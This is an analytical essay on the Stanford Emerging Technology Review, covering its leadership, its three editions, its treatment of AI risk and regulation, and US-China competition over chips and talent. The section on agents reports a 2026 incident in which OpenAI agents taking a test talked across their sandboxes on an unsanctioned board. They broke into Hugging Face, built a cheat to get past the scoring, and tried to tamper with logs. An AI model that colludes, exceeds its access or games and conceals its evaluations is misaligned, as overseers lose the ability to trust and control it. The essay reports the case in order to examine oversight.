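# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review on AI and national security

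## What the Review is, who runs it and how an edition is made

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR, or "the Review") is a report on ten fields of technology for US policymakers. The name also covers the education programme that Stanford University has built around the report. Three parts of the university run the Review: the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre on the Stanford campus; the School of Engineering; and the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Artificial intelligence (AI) comes first among the ten fields because they are listed alphabetically. Stanford has published three editions, dated 2023, 2025 and 2026.

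The report is a primer meant to teach readers with no technical training how a field works, what has changed in it lately and which questions it raises for government. The editors leave out specific policy recommendations. Briefings for officials and boot camps for congressional staff build on the same material. In the foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the three co-chairs say they want to transform technology education for decision makers in business and government so that the United States can seize opportunities and mitigate risks. This goal is openly national, and American leadership in innovation comes first among the observations that guide the programme.

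### How it began

According to the Hoover Institution's transcript of the Washington launch in January 2024, co-chair Amy Zegart said the Review began with a question from Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had visited Stanford two years earlier and asked how the university was thinking about emerging technology. Axios reported in December 2023 (*Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*) that Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director, gathered professors from across the university at a series of lunches and then for a dinner at her house.

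Rice announced the Review on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the plan predates the rush of interest in AI that greeted the first edition a year later. The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022) quotes her calling for "some translation" between the pace of change in Silicon Valley and the way Washington acts. The Hoover Institution reported from the same speech that scientists, and not just policy scholars, were to do the translating. The organisers still say this sets the Review apart. In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs complain that people with limited technological expertise often lead technology policy and education efforts, and say that the Review starts with the science and works towards policy.

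Rice told reporters whom Stanford invited to campus in December 2023 that an earlier generation had brought policy experts and scientists together to navigate the dangers of the nuclear era, and that the new technologies called for the same "teaming" of people from very different worlds. The comparison describes the method fairly but fits the circumstances less well. Nuclear weapons were a single technology owned by governments. The Review covers ten technologies, and its co-chairs write that technology policy is no longer the preserve of government and that officials struggle to keep up with what inventors and investors do. A physicist advising Washington in the 1950s could speak with authority about the state of the art, while an AI professor today often has to describe systems that companies built and that no university could afford to build.

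### The people in charge

Each co-chair is an academic who also holds a leadership post. Rice, a political scientist, directs Hoover. When she took over there, the Hoover Institution noted that she had been national security adviser (2001–2005) and secretary of state (2005–2009). Jennifer Widom, a computer scientist, has been dean of the School of Engineering since March 2017. Stanford School of Engineering's *Dean* describes her research on data management, including systems for data streams and data of uncertain quality. Zegart is a political scientist who studies American intelligence agencies and a senior fellow at Hoover. According to the Hoover Institution's *Technology Policy Accelerator*, she leads the Hoover programme of that name, which houses the Review, and is an associate director of HAI.

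All three held the same posts as of December 2026. Widom was dean in late November, Zegart led the accelerator, and the Hoover Institution's *Inside Hoover's 2026 Fall Retreat* (2026), dated 23 November, refers to Rice as director.

When the Stanford School of Engineering announced the first edition in 2023, it named a fourth co-chair, the economist John Taylor, who was also a Hoover senior fellow. His name is no longer on the title page of the 2026 edition, although the Review's people page still lists him. The 2023 announcement and the invitation to the 2025 launch credited only Hoover and the School of Engineering, but the 2026 foreword also includes HAI as a full partner.

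Two of the three people who signed the foreword have made their careers in foreign policy and national security, and they wrote a book together, *Political Risk*, in 2018. The third is an engineer. Hoover is the senior partner in practice, and Axios called it the "mainstream-conservative think tank leading the effort". As this would suggest, the foreword looks at AI in terms of competition between states.

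Herbert Lin, the director and editor in chief, and Martin Giles, the managing editor, run the Review day to day. Both are fellows at Hoover. Lin has a doctorate in physics and works on cyber policy. He was on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990. From then until 2014 he ran studies of information technology and public policy at the National Research Council, which advises the government on science.

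The Review relies on a faculty council of professors from the fields it covers. Its members include Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and co-director of HAI, for AI; Dan Boneh for cryptography; and Allison Okamura for robotics.

The Review also has an advisory board. The people page lists eleven members, though the list may be out of date, given what the page says about Taylor. Several members once held public office, including former energy secretary Steven Chu, former defence secretary Robert Gates and Jerry McNerney, a former congressman from California. The board also includes Susan Gordon, a director of the defence contractor CACI International; John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford; Lloyd Minor, the dean of its medical school; and Norbert Holtkamp, a science fellow at Hoover. The others come from business and finance: Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; the venture capitalist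 Mary Meeker; Peter Scher, a vice chairman of JPMorgan Chase; and Thomas Siebel of the AI software company C3.ai.

It is harder to establish what these people do for the Review than who they are. Board members attend the seminars where faculty present their fields. Hennessy gave advice at least once, warning, according to Axios, that an annual report would not be enough for policymakers to keep up. The organisers responded by planning further reports, podcasts and events in Washington.

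### From a list of ten to a finished chapter

Work on an edition starts with the choice of fields. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) explains in its executive summary that it includes the current ten because Stanford has deep expertise in them and because they cover many of the technologies that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and other departments have classed as critical. The co-chairs limit themselves to ten fields to control how much they cover and how deeply.

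At the Washington launch, Warner raised the fair question of whether there should be a list of priority technologies at all. Some years before, he had asked the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House science office and the Commerce Department for their lists, and each had a different one. He thanked Stanford for its version but said he was still unsure whether a list focuses attention or limits it, since a breakthrough tomorrow could make it out of date while the government was still acting on it.

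After the editors choose the fields, a tenured Stanford faculty member leads the review of each one. The faculty leads give seminars on their subjects to other contributors, discussants and advisory board members, many of whom work in different areas. These seminars are the closest thing to peer review in the process the co-chairs describe. They are also useful for checking whether non-specialists can follow the material, since a neuroscience talk that loses a semiconductor specialist would probably lose a congressional aide too.

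Postdoctoral scholars and undergraduate research assistants do much of the preparatory work. For the 2026 edition, more than a dozen of them interviewed faculty across the university and drafted background material. The people page lists the fellows of earlier years by field. None of the eighteen fellows in 2023–24 had AI as a field, and one of the fourteen in 2024–25 did, Anka Reuel. The co-chairs count more than a hundred scholars in forty departments and research institutes who take part in the wider programme.

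Every technology chapter follows the same order. It starts with the subfields, concepts and terms a reader needs, then covers recent developments, gives an "over-the-horizon" view of where the field may go, and ends with the policy issues that the contributors think will matter most over the next few years. Two further chapters cover all ten fields together. Chapter 11 discusses fifteen common themes, including "frontier bias", the mistaken assumption that only the newest technologies can transform anything. Chapter 12 groups the material into five policy areas, one of which is national security.

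The editors have chosen breadth over depth, and they tell readers to treat the report as an introductory course. They also insist that a technology's impact depends on more than technical success. Gutenberg had a printing press in 1452, but they say the Dutch produced the first successful newspapers more than 150 years later, and they credit a decision to use less paper. Each chapter therefore ends by covering economics, law and politics.

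### Whose view it is

The Review's co-chairs warn against quoting it as the position of Stanford University. They write that it offers "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford", because a university has no single view of anything. Faculty who worked on the report may disagree with parts of it, and other faculty would probably describe the ten fields differently.

The caveat is slightly at odds with the same foreword's claim that the view from Stanford is unique and more necessary than ever. The two are compatible, because the claim is about Stanford's vantage point and the caveat is about the authority of any particular sentence. The caveat still matters in practice to anyone citing the Review on AI. The AI chapter is the informed judgement of the faculty and researchers who worked on it, and the foreword is the argument of Rice, Widom and Zegart. What any one of them says on a stage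 or in an article is a personal opinion and binds nobody else.

The co-chairs list Alphabet, NVIDIA and Cisco among the companies that Stanford faculty, researchers and former students founded. This record is a qualification, as the co-chairs present it, but it also means that many contributors have close ties to the industries they describe. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer on the faculty council, helped start the chip technology company Rambus. Simone D'Amico, the council's specialist in space, advises four space start-ups, and Zegart is on the board of Kratos, a defence company. Hoover publishes all of these ties in its biographies, and none of them shows that a chapter is slanted. They are a reason to read the policy sections as carefully as advice from any well-connected expert.

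### Three editions and a changing list

The first edition appeared on 14 November 2023 at a campus event where Rice and Widom shared the stage with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023). The second came out on 25 February 2025 in a Senate office building in Washington, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025). For the third, the Hoover Institution scheduled a day of events in Washington on 28 January 2026. The Review is billed as annual, but there is no 2024 edition. According to its website, the team postponed production until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025, which was sensible for a publication that hopes to educate officials.

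The 2026 edition covers developments up to December 2025. A year's lag hardly matters in materials science but matters a great deal in AI, where Hennessy's warning applies most.

The list of fields has been fairly stable. The 2023 edition covered AI, biotechnology and synthetic biology, cryptography, materials science, neuroscience, nuclear technologies, robotics, semiconductors, space and sustainable energy. Lasers replaced nuclear technologies in 2025, and quantum technologies replaced lasers in 2026. The editors now treat lasers as an enabling technology and discuss them among the common themes. Quantum computing was previously part of the semiconductor chapter, and the co-chairs attribute its promotion to current interest in the field and concern about it. The cryptography chapter has also been renamed "cryptography and computer security", and sustainable energy is now "energy technologies".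 The co-chairs say that eight of the ten fields have appeared in all three editions, but the menus on the Review's website show nine if one ignores the renaming.

### The AI Index, and some terms

People easily confuse the Review with the AI Index because HAI is involved in both. The Index is HAI's own annual report, covers only AI, and consists mainly of data on subjects such as research, investment and jobs. The Review explains ten fields, including AI, and uses the Index as a source. For example, the co-chairs use a figure from the 2024 Index when they write that more than 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from US universities went into industry in 2022.

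The Review's executive summary defines AI broadly, as a computer's ability to perform some of the functions associated with the human brain, such as perceiving, reasoning and learning. The policy debate uses narrower terms. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on foundation models. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run and adapt it. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, and here they mostly concern advanced chips bound for China. Basic research, which the co-chairs also call fundamental research, has no foreseeable commercial use, and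 in the United States the federal government is its largest single funder.

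## What the three editions say about AI, its risks and its regulation

The AI chapter in every edition begins with three key takeaways, and two of them have barely changed since 2023. One is that AI is a foundational technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. The other is that even the most advanced AI fails in ways that are unpredictable, hard to fix and not widely appreciated. The third changes with each edition. In the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it was that experts disagree over whether AI threatens human survival. In the Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it was a forecast that mandatory rules would meet stiff opposition while voluntary ones could win support. In the Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is that nations are competing to shape the world's rules for AI.

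None of the chapters explains these changes. Much of the other text is repeated from one edition to the next, including whole paragraphs and examples such as the salmon farmers who sort fish with computer vision, but some of the wording differs. The 2025 chapter says "some researchers expect" AI to assist or replace more workers within five to ten years. The 2026 chapter states the same forecast as fact, with the same footnote. It credits three Stanford contributors: Fei-Fei Li, the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science.

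### Existential risk

The 2023 chapter described the debate over AI's risks without taking a side. It traced the debate to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge volumes of text to predict the next words. Some researchers saw them as the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The argument was that an AGI would run on a computer, so it would probably learn much faster than people and soon surpass them. In May 2023 senior AI researchers released a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Others replied that governments should concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and that unlikely doomsday scenarios distract from them.

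The 2025 chapter kept a section on existential concerns but gave more weight to the skeptics. It dropped the researchers' statement and added that nobody had presented substantial evidence that current models showed sparks of AGI. It still gave a full paragraph to critics of doomsday talk but included little of the argument they were answering.

The 2026 chapter has no such section, and its glossary has no entry for AGI. It comes closest when it mentions an international declaration on managing the risks of highly capable models. This is a serious gap in a primer for Congress, where the subject is actively discussed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, has testified to the Senate about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The chapter covers neither the argument about this risk nor the objections to it.

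### What models get wrong

The 2026 chapter lists seven limitations and risks of current AI. Systems generally cannot explain their reasoning or data sources, which matters most in fields such as medicine. They reproduce bias in their training data, so a facial recognition system trained mainly on one ethnic group may do badly on others. Attackers can fool them with tiny changes to an input. For example, altering a few pixels, in a way the eye cannot see, can make a model classify a stop sign as a yield sign. AI can also produce deepfakes, which are realistic but fake audio and video, and it can disclose personal information from its training data. The other two risks are overtrust by users and hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. According to the chapter, researchers are working on fixes, but these often fail to carry over from one case to another.

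The evidence behind the list varies. For hallucination, the contributors describe a Stanford professor who asked a model in September 2024 for ten of her publications. It returned five real ones and five fabricated ones, then two more fabrications when she pointed out errors. The example illustrates hallucination but doesn't show how often it happens. For overtrust, they cite an experiment in which developers with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. They call the study recent, but the 2023 chapter cited a December 2022 version of it, so the tools it tested are at least four years old by now.

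The contributors did revise their view of deepfakes. The 2025 chapter described fake recordings in Slovakia, New Hampshire and India. A year later, they reported that deepfakes had disrupted the 2024 US elections less than people had feared, and that cruder "cheap fakes" had been more common.

The list no longer includes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, or the tendency of models to become less reliable when an input differs greatly from that data. Both weaknesses seem relevant to national security, since an adversary has a strong motive to tamper with data and wars tend to produce unfamiliar situations.

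### Checking the energy estimate

The contributors use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to illustrate scale. They say training it required about 50 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. The average American household uses about 11,000 kWh a year, so training GPT-4 took roughly as much electricity as 4,500 homes use in a year.

Other numbers in the 2026 chapter make the estimate of 50 million kWh plausible. Training GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about 100 days, which is 60 million chip-hours. Fifty million kWh over 60 million chip-hours comes to about 0.8 kilowatts per chip. An A100 draws up to about 0.4 kilowatts, and the servers and cooling around it draw additional power. This check is probably not independent, because the energy estimate seems to rest on the same reports about the chips. The estimate comes from a blogger, Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen,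 rather than from OpenAI. The 2026 footnote cites the wrong post, one on ChatGPT from December 2022, before GPT-4 came out. The earlier editions cite Ludvigsen's July 2023 post on GPT-4.

The household comparison covers only training. At the contributors' figure of 0.002 kWh per query, 200 million queries a day would use 400,000 kWh, and within about four months ChatGPT's queries would have used more electricity than its training. The contributors add that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have substantially raised the cost of use, but they still give the same per-query figure, which also dates from 2023.

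The estimates of GPT-4's training text also show how rough such numbers can be. The 2023 edition put it at around a million books, and the 2025 edition put it at around 100 million without commenting on the hundredfold difference.

### Agents in the chapter and in 2026

Parts of the AI chapter are older than the 2026 edition's cut-off date. A passage on copyright is dated September 2025, and the chapter lists Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well-known models, though Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. Old model names do little harm to a primer, but the chapter's account of AI agents has aged much worse.

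The 2026 chapter places agents "over the horizon" and explains why they fail. An agent can handle only a limited amount of text at once, which is too little for many multi-step tasks, especially across separate sessions. Agents may also drift from their original goal towards less relevant ones, or get stuck repeating the same steps without progress. Some exhaust their computing resources through repeated retries or inefficient methods. Most cannot communicate smoothly with one another or with outside systems, although the contributors note that companies were adopting a common standard for connecting agents to software tools.

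In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that although each agent worked in a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

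These agents sustained a joint project for days, which doesn't fit well with the chapter's description of agents as forgetful and poor at communicating with each other. More importantly, the failures the contributors describe, such as drift, loops and exhausted resources, make an agent less useful to its owner, whereas the Hugging Face agents did damage because they were persistent and worked well together. In the cybersecurity passage, the contributors similarly discuss attacks on AI systems but not attacks by them. An official who had read the chapter would have expected agents to stall. But the general takeaway about unpredictable failures and unintended consequences was right.

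The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, and the company set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the deeper inquiries METR wants in such cases, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, discussed the case with Patel (2026) in *Ajeya Cotra*, under the heading "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

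### Rules in Washington, the states and abroad

In 2023 the contributors wrote that research on foundational AI was "difficult if not impossible to regulate", especially when other countries had strong incentives to continue it. They thought rules for particular uses were more practical, because health care, finance and law already had regulators.

Most of the 2025 chapter's discussion of federal policy covered President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained advanced systems that posed serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, and to share the results of internal safety tests. The team had delayed the edition until the new administration was in office, but the chapter was still out of date on this point when it appeared, because Donald Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five weeks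 before the launch.

The 2026 chapter reports that Trump replaced Biden's order with one that aimed to promote innovation by removing its restrictions, and that an AI Action Plan followed. The chapter dates the plan to August 2025, but the White House page it cites is dated 23 July. It also notes that the plan fits poorly with proposals to cut research funding.

With less federal regulation to describe, the contributors turn to the states. They list a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, a Texas law against AI used for manipulation, discrimination or deepfakes, and more than fifteen California bills, including one that requires developers to disclose training data. Supporters of state regulation say it lets states test different policies, while critics fear that inconsistent laws will hamper interstate commerce. The contributors do not name California's SB 53, a transparency law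 for the most capable ("frontier") models that passed in autumn 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's implementation of that law as important for AI governance worldwide.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, who works on policy at OpenAI, thinks the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are converging. He attributes the real patchwork problem to messier measures such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services. OpenAI has an interest in the question, but *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the three laws together as "essentially a national framework".

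The contributors call the European Union's AI Act the most ambitious attempt at regulation. The act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses, including predictive policing based only on a person's data profile. It sets requirements, such as human oversight and cybersecurity, for high-risk systems and foundation models. Thirteen independent experts, with input from nearly a thousand participants, wrote a code of practice that shows developers of foundation models how to meet some of these requirements.

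The Stanford Emerging Technology Review then describes a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed cooperation on the risks of highly capable models, and Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit in 2024, participants stressed that national rules should work together. At the 2025 summit in France, governments turned towards innovation and industrial adoption.

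This only partly supports the takeaway that nations are competing to shape global rules. The EU has written rules, but the summits were mostly cooperative, and the chapter's discussion of China covers the spread of Chinese AI rather than Chinese efforts to set standards. Events in 2026 support the takeaway better. Lawfare discussed a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, and the possibility that allies would be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body.

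The 2026 chapter no longer discusses limits on military AI, though it still covers the billions the Defense Department is spending on AI and the fear of falling behind Russia and China. In 2023 and 2025, the contributors discussed the department's ethical principles and whether AI belonged in nuclear command and control. In 2025 they added that the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

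### Mandatory or voluntary?

In the third takeaway of the 2025 edition, the contributors expected AI researchers and companies to resist mandatory rules, "even those to stave off catastrophic risks", and thought self-governance was more likely to win support.

Their main evidence on mandatory rules was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of advanced models liable in civil court for catastrophic harms unless they had taken certain precautions. Opponents said that it defined advanced models badly, would burden start-ups and universities, and would unfairly blame developers for what others built with their models. Sixteen AI organisations had voluntarily agreed at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks. But the contributors also gave a reason to doubt self-governance in the 2025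 chapter, writing that voluntary limits on research run into the same difficulty as regulation because companies worry about less constrained foreign rivals. Companies may well support a voluntary scheme because it constrains them little.

Illinois provided a direct test on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent third-party audit. The law covers frontier companies with revenue above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported,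 and it passed with broad bipartisan support. The aggregator Particle News, in *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, mentions some opposition from trade groups that worried about liability, standards and the effect on open-source work.

The forecast was therefore too broad. Two leading developers backed a mandatory law less than eighteen months after the 2025 edition came out. The law's requirements probably explain much of this support. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophes, whereas SB 315 mainly requires disclosure, reporting and audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Even the higher fine is 0.6 per cent of the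 revenue at which the law begins to apply. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, so nobody yet knows how the companies will behave under it.

### Zegart on independent testing

The 2026 AI chapter calls the evaluation of foundation models an open research problem but does not discuss who should do the evaluating. Amy Zegart has taken up that subject elsewhere. In October 2026 she appeared on a Stanford podcast with Colin Kahl, who directs the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. According to *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026), they discussed why frontier models need independent testing, what the Hugging Face break-in shows about concentrated corporate power, and the blind spots in national defence that arise when private companies, rather than governments, hold the expertise. In a separate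 interview for Stanford Engineering's podcast *The Future of Everything*, Zegart called for "independent capacity", meaning the talent and compute that would let outside researchers "ask hard questions".

Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

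Timing and access may be bigger obstacles than compute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It stands to benefit, since it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless. More compute would help academics study models they can already access, but METR's investigators had to go to OpenAI to see what the agents had done inside the company in July.

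## Competition with China, research funding and the line between informing and advocating

In the foreword to the 2026 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the three co-chairs argue that the United States is neglecting the university research behind its lead in technology while China copies the system that produced that lead. They write that it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead innovation. They think free countries innovate better because researchers there can criticise the government, admit that a project has failed and share their findings without fear of reprisal. They also worry about what autocracies do with technology, and they accuse China of spreading repressive surveillance systems around the world.

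The co-chairs say American leadership has rested on government, private companies and universities. Only universities and the national laboratories, they say, do basic research, which often fails and can take decades to produce useful results. University work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, began fifty years ago, and Google grew out of a 1993 federal grant to Stanford professors for research on digital libraries. Companies cannot take over this work because their investors reasonably expect a return. The co-chairs conclude that the universities' role is at risk and that "there is no plan B". Meanwhile, China is putting more money into basic research and concentrating talent in its own research universities.

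The co-chairs suggest that innovation depends heavily on political freedom, which doesn't fit well with their warning that China is catching up by spending money and building universities. If innovation depended so heavily on freedom, those measures would not be enough for an autocracy to catch up. This objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that the leading country will influence how everyone else uses the technology.

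### The figures behind the argument

The co-chairs' main figure is the share of GDP that the federal government spends on research and development (R&D), which fell by almost two-thirds, from 1.86 per cent in 1964 to 0.66 per cent in 2016. But 1964 was the height of the space race, and the figures cover all federal R&D, including rockets and weapons. They come from a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations report, so the 2016 figure was ten years old when the 2026 edition appeared. The co-chairs add that the United States once spent a larger share of GDP on research than any other country and now ranks eighth. The increases planned under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 did not survive, and current budget proposals would cut the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

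The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also says that in 2024 China overtook the United States in the Nature Index, which tracks contributions to 82 leading science journals. The date must be wrong, since the article it cites came out in May 2023.

The United States still spends more on basic research than China, but Chinese spending is growing six times as fast. A chart in the foreword projects that China will take the lead by the end of the decade. The projection uses OECD data to extend each country's rate of change between 2012 and 2024, so it assumes that both will keep to their earlier paths. A slowdown in China would delay the change in lead. The cuts that the Trump administration proposed for fiscal year 2026, which the projection leaves out, would bring it closer if Congress passed them. The chart shows each country's total spending on basic research, including spending by companies,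 so it is not direct evidence of a federal retreat from research funding.

The co-chairs compare Princeton's computing power with Meta's. Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, while Meta planned to have 350,000 of them, more than 1,100 times as many, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. Because Meta also needs chips to run products for its users, the gap in research capacity is smaller, but still very large.

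The AI chapter of the 2026 Stanford Emerging Technology Review similarly argues that the United States is "eating its seed corn", because the AI students who join companies will not be training the next generation. Only about 20 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took academic jobs in 2022, and fewer than 1 per cent went into government. Companies pay far more, make funding decisions faster than government grant makers and already have the computing facilities. China, Canada and Britain are also recruiting researchers, and according to the chapter, changes in US immigration policy have driven some top scientists away and deterred foreign students.

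Some support for this diagnosis comes from outside Stanford. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to a House committee in April 2026. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) lists computing power for basic research as one of three gaps in American AI that need government support, along with energy and open-weight models.

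### Restraining China or moving faster

In its AI chapter, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes two national strategies. American companies keep building more capable models, while China is spreading existing AI through its schools, factories and government offices, hoping to secure a lasting advantage at home and abroad. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's help China do this. Those models and new methods of training with less compute also weaken American efforts at containment. The Review says Washington can restrain its rivals with export controls, speed up innovation at home and the adoption of American products abroad, or attempt both, but it does not recommend which to choose.

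Their account of export policy stops in August 2025, when Trump and Xi Jinping were reportedly considering a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if the US government received 15 per cent of the revenue. In April 2026, Chan said controls on cutting-edge chips were still in force, as were efforts to keep China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. He thought the controls had slowed Chinese AI by limiting access to compute, and he put China's best models several months or more behind America's. In a June podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), he again said the controls were working in the near term. The two governments were still competing over chips in September, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026).

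Chan is less confident about the long run, because the controls also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese firms supplied nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. Part of that shift comes from Nvidia's restricted access to the market, and Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers. Even so, Chan expects the controls to delay China's progress rather than stop it. He would keep the controls but put most of the effort into strengthening American AI.

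### DeepSeek and the people who built it

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, wiping out $600 billion in market value. The co-chairs treat the episode as a warning against "frontier bias", since it showed that success does not always require the most advanced computing resources.

This is partly right. DeepSeek used its chips unusually well, but it also needed a lot of them. It reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a twentieth of the 60 million implied by the reports about GPT-4, although DeepSeek's chips were newer and faster. But the famous price of $6 million covered only the final training run. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates that the true computing costs were closer to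 half a billion dollars.

Zegart and Emerson Johnston, a Stanford master's student, were more interested in DeepSeek's staff. They collected the names of the 223 people credited on the five research papers the company had published since its founding. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to trace where they had studied and worked. They could review 211 of the 223 and found institutional histories for 201.

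Of those 201, all but four had been affiliated with a Chinese institution, and 111 had never had an affiliation outside China. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and for 31 of them it lasted a single year. Just seven moved from China to the United States and stayed there. The authors were also more experienced than press reports had suggested. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1 model, though the median for all DeepSeek authors was only 249.

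Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and spending on compute cannot by themselves protect America's lead, because talent matters too and the best researchers now have other options. Their June 2026 update, from the Hoover Institution, added two DeepSeek papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 per cent had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, slightly less than the year before. Zegart and Johnston now describe two problems for the United States: it trains researchers who then leave, and China produces leading researchers who never come.

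The study supports the second of these claims much better than the first. Everyone in the sample worked on papers for a Chinese company, so it is no surprise that most of those who had trained in America had gone home. A Chinese graduate who stayed in California to work for Google would be unlikely to appear in the sample. To measure how many people the United States retains, Zegart and Johnston would have to follow everyone who came, including those who never worked for DeepSeek.

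The data probably also contain namesakes mistaken for the same person. Common names, abbreviations and variant spellings make it hard to tell authors apart in such databases, a difficulty that *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) examines. Zegart and Johnston list Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but he took both of his degrees at Zhejiang University in China. Their list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company, and the hospital appears as one researcher's current affiliation.

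Errors like these would credit the real authors with foreign experience they never had, so the share who never left China could be even higher than the study's estimate. But a catalogue of publications can miss someone who took a degree abroad without publishing there. The broad finding that China can train much of a leading AI team at home seems sound, though I would not rely much on the individual career paths or the citation counts.

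### What Rice and Zegart say for themselves

Rice is blunter when speaking for herself than in the foreword. In Stanford Engineering's podcast interview *The future of emerging technologies*, she puts herself in the "run hard and run fast" camp and favours light regulation. She accepts that there will be mistakes, but wants them to happen in a democracy, where Congress holds hearings and reporters investigate. She says China would hide them, as she believes it did with COVID. At the January 2026 launch, according to the Hoover Institution, she similarly said that accountability through elected representatives and a free press was another reason for the United States to lead.

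The argument is persuasive, but it depends on outsiders being able to find out what went wrong. Hearings and newspapers work slowly, and much of what matters in AI happens inside private companies. The independent testing Zegart calls for would help outsiders learn more, but it conflicts somewhat with light-touch regulation if companies can refuse to let the testers in. Rice also has a commercial tie to the industry. Her biography on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review website lists her as a director of the AI software company C3.ai.

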